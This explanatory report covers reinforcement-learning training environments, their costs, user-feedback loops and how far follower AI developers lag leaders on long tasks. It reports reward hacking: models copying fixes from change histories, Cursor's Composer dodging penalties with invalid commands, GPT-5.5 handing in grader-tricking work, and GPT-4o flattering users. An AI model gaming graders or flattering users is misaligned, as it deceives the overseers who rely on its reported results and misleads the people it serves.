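Barber and Denain describe each task in a reinforcement-learning (RL) environment as a prompt plus a grader, which can be a program or another model. They gathered answers for Epoch AI from 18 people at RL environment start-ups and AI developers.

Suppose the environment is the code of a hotel-booking website from just before its programmers fixed a bug in counting nights across the end of a month. The prompt describes the bug, and the model has tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. When the model stops, the grader runs tests that the model has not seen. Some failed on the starting code and should now pass, while others passed and should still pass. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

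The model tries the same task several times, and the training algorithm compares the attempts. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that DeepSeek researchers published in 2024, attempt i gets an advantage of:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the attempt's reward, and the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts in the group. If two of eight attempts succeed, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each failure about −0.58. The algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make tokens in successful attempts more likely and tokens in failed attempts less likely.

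If a model's attempts at a task all succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare and the model learns nothing. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees therefore wanted the model to solve a task at least 2 to 3% of the time. At 2%, a group of 64 attempts has about a 73% chance of including at least one success. Tasks also become too easy as the model improves, and one interviewee suggested dropping them at a success rate of about 70%. A leader's old tasks are therefore less useful for training its next model, and the leader has to keep paying for harder ones.

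### How a faulty grader teaches cheating

A code repository normally keeps a history of every change. If the developer forgets to remove the later changes from the booking website's history, the model can find the programmers' own repair and copy it. The tests pass, so the grader gives full marks. If the model makes the other seven attempts without copying and they all fail, the copied attempt has an advantage of 2.65 and each of the others has −0.38. Training then makes the model more likely to look for the answer next time, a problem researchers call reward hacking.

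Barber and Denain's interviewees consistently named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of an environment, and one founder said achieving it takes "many many iterations". Followers seem to struggle with it. *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety* (CMLKevin and Sun, 2026) reports that two-thirds of the environments Xiaomi released with its MiMo v2.6 model leaked information through their change histories. It also says that Chinese developers assign few people to the problem. CMLKevin and Sun plan to audit environments for these developers, so they have some incentive to make the problem look serious.

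Graders that many experts have used can be faulty too. *AI 数据公司凶猛* (黄小艺 and 王兆洋, 2026) reports that OpenAI checked 138 problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and found substantial flaws in 59.4% of them. The simulated website or repository is easier to copy than a reliable grader, which takes patient checking by people who know how models cheat.

### What environments cost

*RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that more than 35 companies had started selling training environments by January 2026, most with fewer than 20 employees. *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million* (Shao, 2026) describes a seller of financial environments with nine employees, four leading American AI developers as customers, and annualized sales in the tens of millions of dollars.

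Larger firms such as Mercor, Surge and Turing recruit lawyers, doctors, bankers and programmers to write tasks. An expert describes a realistic piece of work and writes an example solution, often with a rubric listing the points a good answer should cover. A second AI model can then grade the trained model's attempts against the rubric, which makes reinforcement learning possible for work that has no single right answer.

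Barber and Denain collected these prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000, according to one interviewee |
| One task | usually $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Supplier's contract | often six or seven figures a quarter |
| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

The computing power for training on a task can cost as much as the task itself. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* assumes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each, at $15 per million tokens. That is $480 per training run, or $2,400 if the developer uses the task in five runs. Mechanize sells environments and wants buyers to pay for better ones. A developer running its own model should also pay less than $15 per million tokens. But even at a fifth of that token price, the compute would cost about as much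 as a cheap task.

Estimates of what leaders spend vary widely. The news site The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year, though it may never spend that amount. *Foreign influence risks in the AI data annotation sector* (Hovde, 2025) estimates that each leading developer spends roughly $1 billion a year, but that figure includes prepared training data of every kind. *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, from the investor Wing VC, estimates that Anthropic spends only tens of millions a year with suppliers of coding and computer-use environments, and it doesn't count other kinds of environment.

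Suppliers' accounts are better evidence. Mercor's revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI developers, according to a financial document obtained by The Information and cited by 茄子 (2026) in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*. AI developers therefore paid one supplier about $560 million in six months for both expert data and environments. Total spending by the leaders could well exceed $1 billion a year.

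That would still be small next to their spending on compute. Barber and Denain cite a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development compute in 2026. A follower that can afford the compute for large-scale reinforcement learning can probably afford the environments too.

### Followers as customers

Many suppliers will sell to followers. Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sold environments to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that the environments did much to improve Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded in a November joint report with the House committee on China that American firms were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

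The size of this trade is uncertain. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026) cites a Forbes report that the six largest Chinese developers spend about $500 million a year with American data-labelling firms. The estimate came from two entrepreneurs, who said they heard it from executives at Tencent and ByteDance. It covers ordinary labelling as well as environments.

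Figures for individual suppliers are much smaller. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that Mercor got about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from Chinese developers and that AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers. Mercor's 2% is probably between $6 million and $10 million for the quarter. Either Surge and others supply most of the rest, or the $500 million figure is too high. Huxiu's *大模型数据的隐秘江湖* (2026) puts China's whole budget for core high-end data at no more than about 2 billion yuan, or roughly $300 million.

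Mercor has published one result that suggests what such purchases can do. After Alibaba's Qwen3.5 was trained further on 1,928 tasks prepared by Mercor's specialists, its success rate on 480 separate tasks rose from 16% to 27%. At Barber and Denain's usual prices, the 1,928 tasks would cost between about $0.4 million and $3.9 million. This suggests that a developer can buy a gain in one kind of work cheaply, but it is weak evidence of wider ability, because Mercor had a product to sell and the test tasks probably resembled the training tasks.

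Exclusivity costs four to five times as much, so leaders are unlikely to pay for it on everything. Anything not sold exclusively may reach followers later, perhaps at a discount, as Brand suggested in his July podcast with Lambert. Leaders have also begun to build more environments themselves, partly to keep their training priorities confidential. Mercor's rivals have criticised it for selling training data to Chinese clients, and its chief executive denies helping anyone copy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models (Куликова, in *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor*). Mercor now plans an Asian office, partly to win more Chinese model developers as clients (Osawa, in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*).

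Until recently, Chinese developers had hardly tried to buy environments. They mostly built their own because the data on sale was poor, according to Lambert, quoted in May by bayesiansapien (2026). By July, Lambert and Brand were hearing of new Chinese data companies and of developers who wanted to buy from them. In September one such company, UniPat, was reportedly in talks to raise money at a valuation of $2.5 billion, less than a year after its founding.

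The quality of Chinese data is still uneven. Huxiu describes a 5-million-yuan order that passed through so many subcontractors that the price per item fell to between 1.5 and 3 yuan. The supplier labelled the first 5% carefully and padded the rest. Buyers now train small models with and without a supplier's data to see whether it helps, and blacklist suppliers whose data doesn't. These tests take compute and researchers' time, which adds to the cost of buying data.

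### Environments that followers build

DeepSeek described its own collection in its December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2:

| Kind of work | Tasks | Environment | Source of the prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 50,275 | Real | Written by models |
| Coding | 24,667 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| Using a code interpreter | 5,908 | Real | Taken from existing material |
| General tool use | 4,417 | Generated | Written by models |

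The 4,417 general tasks ran in 1,827 generated environments. DeepSeek used more than 10% as much compute for post-training as for pre-training, which was a large share for the time. Kourabi and Patel put Alibaba's share at around 5% and thought Google's was probably below 5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Other followers have built training environments on a similar scale. For Kimi K2, Moonshot collected more than 3,000 real software tools and generated over 20,000 synthetic ones, then had models invent tasks for them and play the user. Z.ai reported more than 10,000 coding environments in nine programming languages for GLM-5. Smaller developers can start from shared collections. The American start-up Prime Intellect runs a public hub of environments and pays bounties for new ones, including copies of well-known benchmarks and small AI research tasks. Sharing helps followers most in subjects that many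 people already work on, and leaders can use the hub too.

### Can AI write the environments?

If a model can produce good environments by itself, a follower doesn't need expensive experts or American suppliers. The creation of coding tasks is already largely automated. Kourabi and Patel describe a public project, SWE-rebench, that began with about 450,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. A model worked out how to install the software in each repository, and a program kept only the changes that made a failing test pass without breaking others. That left 21,336 tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. Another project gets more tasks from each repository by having a model insert new bugs into working code.

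Models can also build whole simulated applications. In *Agent World Model* (2026), a model is given a scenario and a list of tasks, then designs a database and fills it with invented records. It then writes the tools an agent uses to read and change the records, and a check for each task. Because the application's state is stored in the database, the check can use the changes recorded there instead of relying on the agent's account. *MintAct* (2026) used a coding agent to generate imitation phone and desktop programs, and trained on about 16,300 tasks in 3,348 of these environments.

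A model may be able to set problems harder than it can solve, because hiding an answer in a database and checking for it can be much easier than finding it with a few limited tools. On a sample of DeepSeek's generated general tasks, an earlier version of DeepSeek's own model solved only 12%, and GPT-5 solved 62%. Some methods can't produce such hard problems. *Mock Worlds, Real Skills* (2026) describes keeping a rewritten search or mathematics problem only if a larger model gave the same answer three times, which removes anything that model finds difficult.

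Generated tasks still need filtering, which takes compute but little human labour. *KARL* (2026), a paper on training an agent to answer questions from document collections, describes discarding questions that nearly every attempt answered correctly, then having a second model check the quality of the rest. DeepSeek kept a general task only if its model solved it at least once in 100 attempts.

Making environments realistic is harder. A researcher told Barber and Denain that most people who copy websites with AI produce a "buggy website which isn't useful". A model trained on an inaccurate copy of accounting software will learn habits that fail in the real program. Skills also transfer only partly. DeepSeek found that training on its generated general tasks improved the model on outside tests of tool use, but training only on coding and search did not. So a follower needs environments for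 each broad kind of work, and people who know what good work looks like in each.

AI-written training environments have made it cheap to copy capabilities in coding, search and ordinary office software. They have helped followers less in medicine, law and finance, where leaders still pay experts to write tasks. But followers can easily afford to hire experts too. Private environments therefore seem to give leaders a head start of months in each new subject, and leaders can stay ahead only by moving on to new subjects.

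### How use becomes training data

A data flywheel is a loop in which use of a product produces data that improves the product, which in turn attracts more use. Few users ever rate an answer, so developers also infer what users thought from what they did next:

- If a user accepts an edit and it is still in the code later, the edit was probably good. The algorithm can reward it directly.
- If a user asks for a second answer and keeps it, the developer has a pair of answers, one apparently better than the other.
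- If a user corrects the model's work, the corrected version can serve as an example to imitate.
- If a user abandons a session, the task may have been too hard. The developer can rebuild it as an environment. But the user may also have left because the first answer was enough.

The basic feedback loop is easy to build, but the users it depends on are scarce. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes adding the loop to Continue, a free code editor. The modified editor reports a success if the user presses Tab to accept a suggestion, and a failure if the user does something else or waits more than ten seconds.

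### What Cursor gained from its users

Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, has published the most detailed results. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. They wanted it to show a suggestion only if the user had at least a 25% chance of accepting it. In a simplified version of their reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is:

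0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so the model learns to suggest nothing when it is unsure. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the number of requests was unchanged, users accepted almost the same number of suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). The benefit was fewer interruptions, which programmers will notice, but the figures are not evidence that the new model knows more about code.

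In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe training Composer, Cursor's coding agent, on its users' reactions. Each round takes about five hours and involves collecting billions of tokens of use, turning users' reactions into rewards, updating the model and testing it for new faults. In a comparison on live users, the share of edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies from users fell by 3.13%, and delays fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest, but several rounds a day could add up to more if each one still helps.

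Composer also learned to cheat in two ways. Cursor discarded examples in which the agent gave a tool an invalid command, so Composer began issuing invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which let it avoid the penalty. Later it put off risky edits by asking the user questions, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Cursor's staff found both behaviors and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that users make such cheating easier to catch, because a person with work to finish notices when the agent stops doing it.

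Both systems learn best from users' reactions to their current version. Once the model changes, old logs describe choices it might no longer make. A follower therefore cannot get the same benefit by buying a leader's old logs, and the leader's own logs do not stay as useful, so leader and follower both need current users.

### When a data loop protects a leader

In *Data-enabled learning, network effects, and competitive advantage* (2023), the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright study such loops in general by modeling firms whose products improve as they serve more customers. Firms may learn across users, so that one customer's data improves the product for everyone, or within users, so that the product improves for each customer the longer they use it. Learning within users makes it harder for customers to switch, because a new supplier has to start learning about them from scratch.

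How long a leader stays ahead depends partly on how long more data keeps improving its product. If improvement levels off after a certain amount of data, a follower catches up once it has that amount, even if the leader has much more. In a 2020 article for *Harvard Business Review*, Hagiu and Wright give the example of smart thermostats, which need only a few days to learn a household's habits. Driver-assistance systems, by contrast, keep gaining useful information from rare situations on the road. The advantage also shrinks if old data loses its value quickly, or if rivals can copy the improvement without the data.

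AI models involve some of both kinds of learning. With 10,000 reactions to a common request, a developer can estimate a 25% acceptance rate to within about half a percentage point. A hundred times more data would make the estimate ten times more precise, which hardly matters. But a request that comes once in a million sessions would come up about once a day in a product with a million daily sessions, and only three or four times a year in one with ten thousand. The leaders' extra users should therefore help most with unusual work.

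Lambert's prediction that user feedback will help closed developers pull ahead fits this pattern. In his mid-2026 predictions for Interconnects, he described learning from people who use Claude Code and Codex at work as the first technical area that closed developers could clearly dominate. Google has another opportunity because it owns office programs that hundreds of millions of people use, though Kourabi and Patel thought internal politics might slow it down.

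Lambert predicted this but gave no measurement of how much the leaders gain from feedback. Cursor's results show that the method works, but not that its benefits keep growing with the number of users. Testing this would require training the same model on feedback from, say, one million, ten million and a hundred million sessions, which only a company with a widely used product can do.

### What user approval taught GPT-4o

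More feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had begun to flatter users, praise poor ideas, and encourage users' anger and impulsive plans. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

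In trials with a small share of users, people seemed to like OpenAI's new model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released it. Cursor's users could expose Composer's tricks because they needed working code, but ChatGPT's users were rewarding the fault itself, so more ratings would not have revealed it.

Feedback is therefore most trustworthy when later events confirm it, such as an edit staying in the code for weeks. But in those cases a follower can often write a test and train in a simulation instead. User data protects a leader most in work that is too varied to simulate but has results users can judge, such as an analyst's report that a client accepts or sends back.

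### Who has the users?

Some followers have many users. According to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (Wu, Denain and Ho, 2026), MiniMax earned around 70% of its revenue in 2024 and 2025 from consumer products such as the companion app Talkie, and 73% of its 2025 revenue came from outside mainland China. ByteDance's Doubao is one of China's most popular chatbots. But conversations with a companion app are of little use for training a model to repair software, and training on those users' approval risks making the model flatter them.

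Other followers see little of what their customers do. Z.ai earned 73.7% of its 2025 revenue from running models on customers' own machines, where the records normally stay with the customer. Open-weight developers also see little when someone else runs their model. Lambert and Brand note that the Chinese developers serve few users compared with ChatGPT. This saves them computing power but gives them less feedback.

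Followers can try to buy the user data they lack. 黄小艺 and 王兆洋 report that the founder of an AI application asked a friend at DeepSeek about technical trends, and the friend urged him to sell his users' data. Records of user behaviour sell for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440), and a record of a complete piece of work can sell for around 10,000 yuan. Followers can turn these records into practice tasks or examples for their models to imitate, but the records cannot show how users would react to the follower's own model.

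Privacy rules limit the leaders as well. OpenAI does not train on its business customers' data by default. In 2025 Anthropic began asking consumers whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions, but the change did not include commercial customers. Companies' confidential work is probably the most useful material for training agents, but leaders are least free to use it. So a leader with a billion users may learn from only a small part of the difficult work its model does.

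A company can also have the users without having a frontier model. Cursor built Composer 2 from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that with the next version, Composer 2.5, Cursor's agent averaged $0.44 per task in fast mode on Artificial Analysis's coding index, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at maximum effort. It also outperformed Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 at their lower effort settings. Cursor has not published how much of these results came from user feedback and how much from simulated tasks. But the feedback went to Cursor, not Moonshot, so an open-weight developer may supply a model that another company successfully improves with user feedback, and learn nothing from that feedback.

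## Does the lag grow with the length of the task?

Good training environments and feedback from working users should help leaders most on long jobs, where an AI agent has many chances to go wrong. Followers tend to trail by more points on long tasks than on short ones. But a bigger difference in scores doesn't necessarily mean a longer lag in months, and the evidence on whether followers take longer to catch up on long tasks is mixed.

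### Small errors over many steps

Suppose a task has n steps, all of which must succeed, and an agent gets each one right with probability p, whatever happened before. Its chance of finishing the task is:

p^n

On a 100-step task, an agent that is 99% reliable per step finishes 37% of the time, while one that is 98% reliable finishes 13% of the time. A difference of one percentage point per step becomes a difference of more than 20 points over the whole task.

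This compounding widens the gap in scores, but it doesn't lengthen the lag by itself. Suppose a leader improved from 98% to 99% reliability per step over the past six months, and a follower has just reached 98%. The follower now finishes 13% of 100-step tasks, as the leader did six months ago, so it is six months behind on both single steps and long tasks. The lag grows with length only if followers are further behind in something that matters more on long tasks, such as noticing a mistake or keeping to a plan for hours.

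Real agents can also fix their mistakes. If both agents in the example fix nine out of ten, the more accurate one finishes about 90% of the time and the other about 82%. If the more accurate agent fixes only half of its mistakes while the other still fixes nine out of ten, the more accurate agent finishes less often, about 61% of the time compared with 82%.

Floyd argues in *Your Benchmark Measures a Sprint. Your Agent Runs a Marathon* that errors can also compound faster than the formula suggests, because one wrong step spoils the steps built on it. This matters for agents that would otherwise have recovered. But in the simple formula, a single error already ruins the task, so further errors in the same run do no extra harm.

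Results from the evaluator METR suggest that GPT-5 failed mostly because particular tasks contained something it could not do, rather than because of random slips. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every run were a coin toss, all six would have the same result on only about 3% of tasks.

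### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the agent's chance of success is:

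P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of t. Fitting it gives h, the 50% time horizon, and b, which sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The horizon describes how hard the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents usually finish several times faster than people.

METR also reports an 80% horizon. At that length the agent's odds of success are four to one instead of even, so the task has to be shorter by a factor of 4^(1/b). Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists these values from METR's data:

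| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours |

Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If agents failed at a constant rate per step, it would be about a third. The actual curve of success rate against task length is flatter because agents fail at some short tasks and succeed at some very long ones. The choice of reliability level also affects comparisons between developers. Opus 4.6 has twice GPT-5.4's horizon at 50% reliability but only 1.3 times its horizon at 80%.

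Horizons for the best models are very uncertain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by METR's Ajeya Cotra, gives a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The range is wide partly because METR has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they take humans. METR considers figures above 16 hours unreliable on that set of tasks. It could not settle on a figure for GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated. Metavert reports that the model's horizon is about 11 hours if cheating counts as failure and over 270 hours if it counts as success. METR has since moved to harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, doubling about every 3.6 months.

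### Followers' time horizons

When METR last updated its main results page, in May 2026, the newest open-weight model there was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, from November 2025. Its 50% horizon was 58 minutes and its 80% horizon was 15 minutes. It was roughly level with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was more than eight months older. GPT-5, three months older than Kimi K2 Thinking, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes.

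A lag of eight months is not unusual for a held-out test, so this result does not show that task length is the cause. The result is also a year old, and Moonshot has released much stronger models since. Even an ordinary lag can produce a large difference in hours. When leaders' horizons double every 3.6 months, a follower that stays six months behind will have a horizon less than a third as long.

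Task length is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. A follower that moves from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore made much less progress than one that moves from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both horizons grew tenfold.

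*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a consistent error in the human task times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error would shift leaders and followers in the same direction, so it should distort comparisons between models less than it distorts the horizons themselves.

### Short and long cyberattacks

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the same followers on short and long hacking tasks. The short tasks in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* were 70 narrow ones, each needing a particular skill such as reverse engineering or attacking a website. The easiest were for technically minded novices and the hardest for experts with ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

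The long test, The Last Ones, is the 32-step network attack that Kimi K3 later attempted. It covers about 20 machines and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI ran each model ten times, with up to 100 million tokens per run.

| Follower | Closest match on the 70 narrow tasks | Closest match on the 32-step network |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, 4 months older | Opus 4.5, nearly 7 months older |
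| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5, 5 months older | Worse than Sonnet 4.5, 7 months older |

Both followers were further behind on the long attack than on the narrow tasks, and AISI found broadly similar results on its other simulated networks. GLM-5.2's lag on the narrow tasks was the same at all four difficulty levels, so the longer lag on the network probably isn't just because the steps are harder. However, only eight of the narrow tasks were at expert level.

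AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has far fewer networks than narrow tasks. The lags are also coarse, since GLM-5.2's extra lag comes from matching Opus 4.5 instead of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released only two and a half months later.

A single obstacle may explain much of that difference. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI cannot tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or could no longer sustain a long plan. If it lacked the skill, the length of the task would not explain the stall. AISI also did little to tune its set-up for the open-weight models, so it thinks it slightly underestimated them. Kimi K3, announced about a month after GLM-5.2, got about six steps further on average.

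### Software projects that take weeks

*SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) sets much longer tasks. Its 20 projects would take a human expert 40 to 400 hours, and include writing a C compiler, rebuilding the chat service Slack and moving a large program to another language. Agents get 2 to 10 hours. They can run some tests as they work, but they must pass stricter hidden tests to get credit. A C compiler, for example, gets no credit if it fails on any of about 900 programs.

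Desai and colleagues ran 13 combinations of model and agent software five times on each task, and none passed more than 30%. In 42% of the 526 failures they examined, the agent handed in code that did not work, and in 31% it ran out of time. All but two of the failures showed signs of poor checking, meaning better tests by the agent might have exposed the fault. Some agents got stuck repeating themselves, and one issued the same command 877 times in a row.

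The next table gives the percentage of tasks passed. Floyd quotes the first set of scores from the benchmark's leaderboard. Moonshot AI published the second set with Kimi K3 in July.

| Model | Leaderboard | Moonshot's launch results |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | – | 42 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 | 40 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | – | 39 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 35 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 13 | 13 |
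| GPT-5.5 | 12 | 14 |

GLM-5.2's deficit depends heavily on which score for Opus 4.8 is right. On the leaderboard, Opus 4.8's odds of success are 2.4 times GLM-5.2's, only slightly more than the 2.2 times that CAISI found on SWE-bench Verified, where the repairs are much shorter. With Moonshot's score for Opus 4.8, the ratio is 4.5. Both scores come from running Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, Anthropic's own agent software, so other settings probably explain most of the difference between them. Moonshot took GLM-5.2's score from Z.ai instead of testing the model, so GLM-5.2 might also have scored higher under Moonshot's settings.

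GLM-5.2's lag looks short when measured in time, because it slightly outscored GPT-5.5 on the leaderboard only 51 days after OpenAI released that model. But Desai and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 handed in work designed to trick the grader in 26% of its runs on this test, all of which scored zero. The rate for Opus 4.7 was 0.5%.

Kimi K3's 42% is the best evidence that the ability to do long tasks is not especially hard to copy. Floyd had predicted that the best open-weight model would trail the best closed one by at least ten points on SWE-Marathon, or its replacement, through the end of 2026. Moonshot's figures contradict this, but Moonshot developed K3, and the figures cover only 20 tasks. Fable 5's score is also a poor comparison, since Opus 4.8 handled any requests that Fable 5 refused. On FrontierSWE, another test with tasks lasting many hours, K3 came second with 81.2, behind Fable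 5 at 86.6 and ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol at 71.3.

K3 is also close to the leaders on short tasks. Ruby on Rails (2026), the web-software project, tested 17 models on 21 programming tasks, which took the leading Claude models a median of 5 to 10 minutes per run. K3 and Fable 5 both passed 90% of runs, and the best models passed 92%. If these results and Moonshot's are both right, K3's lag does not grow much between tasks that take minutes and projects that take weeks. But Snorkel AI (2026) judged K3 to be at the level of the leaders' previous generation on its own coding test, Senior SWE-Bench.

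### Solving a task once and solving it every time

K3 may be less consistent than its average scores suggest. Together AI, which sells access to open-weight models, ran K3 and Fable 5 four times each on 113 coding tasks. K3 solved 101 of the tasks at least once, and Fable 5 solved 100. But K3 solved only 45 tasks on all four attempts, while Fable 5 solved 58.

On a single attempt, K3 succeeded about 68% of the time and Fable 5 about 70%. This small difference would matter in a long project made up of many such tasks, where one failure can delay everything after it. It would matter less if a program could check each part and the agent could try again.

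### Followers that train for long tasks

Some of the earlier gap probably existed because followers had not concentrated on long tasks. Z.ai advertised GLM-5.2 as "built for long-horizon tasks", and it scored 13% on SWE-Marathon, up from 1% for GLM-5.1. Moonshot also particularly emphasized long, difficult work when training K3, and warns that this has made K3 too willing to make decisions on the user's behalf.

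Moonshot's main demonstration of K3 was a 48-hour run in which the model designed a small chip without help and tested it in simulation. In another trial, K3 and its rivals had up to 24 hours to speed up low-level programs for AI chips, and K3 performed about as well as Fable 5. Moonshot says an early version of K3 was already doing most of this kind of work inside the company. The chip run shows that K3 can sometimes stay on task for two days, but we can't tell from it how often K3 succeeds, because Moonshot chose the example and did not report the number of attempts.

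### How much depends on the harness?

The agent program around a model, called a harness, stores the model's notes and selects the text the model receives at each step. The harness matters more as tasks get longer, because the work no longer fits into what the model can process at once. An average attempt at SWE-Marathon used 27 million tokens, while the models could process at most about a million at a time. The models wrote only about 0.5% of the tokens, and most of the rest was earlier material that the harness sent again with each new request. When that material grows too long, the harness has to shorten or summarise it, and may lose information needed for the task.

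Some followers' models, including Kimi K2.6, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7, were at a disadvantage here because their context windows held only about 200,000 to 260,000 tokens, so their harnesses had to cut material much sooner. K3's context window holds a million tokens, the same as the Claude models in the test.

The same model can behave very differently in different harnesses. GPT-5.5 typically used 12 times as many tokens per attempt in Codex, OpenAI's own harness, as in Terminus 2, a simple harness that works with any model. Cheating was involved in 57% of its failures in Terminus 2, compared with 24% in Codex. Agents repeated 32% of their commands in Terminus 2 and 4% in Claude Code. Desai and colleagues ran DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.1 and MiniMax M2.7 only in Terminus 2, so comparing those results with a leader's model in the leader's own harness would mix the effect of the model with the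 effect of the harness.

The harness's effect on scores is easier to measure on shorter tasks. The Terminal-Bench leaderboard, which ranks agents on command-line work, lists three leading models in both their makers' harnesses and Terminus 2. Compared with Terminus 2, the makers' harnesses added 5.2 points for GPT-5.5, 4.3 for Opus 4.8 and 2.7 for Fable 5. The differences between the models were about as large. In the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, Codex improved GPT-5's result by 25% over Terminus 2 but GPT-5.4's by only 4%. Newer models may therefore depend less on the harness, at least on tasks of that length.

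Floyd argues that better harnesses will favour leaders, because a leader can train its model and build its harness to suit each other. In Floyd's view, followers can copy the harness but not its fit with the model. The evidence so far does not support this very well. On this year's Mathematical Olympiad problems, a more elaborate harness helped GLM-5.2 more than it helped Opus 4.8. K3 scored its 42% on SWE-Marathon in Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness, where it narrowly beat Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

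The fit between model and harness still matters for followers. Moonshot warns that K3's work can become very unstable if a harness doesn't return all of the model's earlier reasoning, or if a user switches to K3 partway through a session. An evaluator who overlooked this would probably see K3 do worst on the longest tasks, and could easily mistake a software fault for a weakness in the model.

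## Does the ability to do AI research lag more than other skills?

AI research is the long task that most affects the lag itself, because a developer whose models do it well can build its next models faster. Followers have matched the leaders at one part of it, writing fast code for AI chips. On broader tests of research engineering, they trailed by eight months or more, but those results are over a year old. Nobody seems to have measured whether followers lag in choosing what to study, and the leaders' own models still appear weak at that.

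### Testing research in parts

Evaluators split AI research into pieces small enough to score:

- KernelBench, from researchers at Stanford, tests the writing of kernels, the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a chip. It measures how often a kernel gives correct results and runs faster than the standard version.
- PostTrainBench tests training and tuning. An agent gets a small base model, one chip and ten hours to raise the model's score on a given benchmark.
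- WeirdML tests similar skills on unusual problems. A model writes code that trains a small network, sees how well the network did, and gets a few more tries.
- PaperBench, from OpenAI, asks an agent to reproduce published machine-learning papers from scratch. The papers' authors helped to write the marking schemes.
- RE-Bench, from METR, has seven open-ended engineering problems, such as making a training program run faster. Human experts worked on them for eight hours at a time.

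Kernels matter to research because researchers must test each new idea for a model's design in a series of experiments. As scaling01 explains, standard software uses chips inefficiently, so a model that writes good kernels saves researchers time and money.

There is no established benchmark for choosing what to study. It may take months to see whether a research direction was worth pursuing, and a laboratory rarely learns what its rejected ideas would have produced.

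### Which leaders have followers matched?

The table shows the leader that each follower matched and the time between the two models' releases.

| Part of research | Test | Follower | Leader it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
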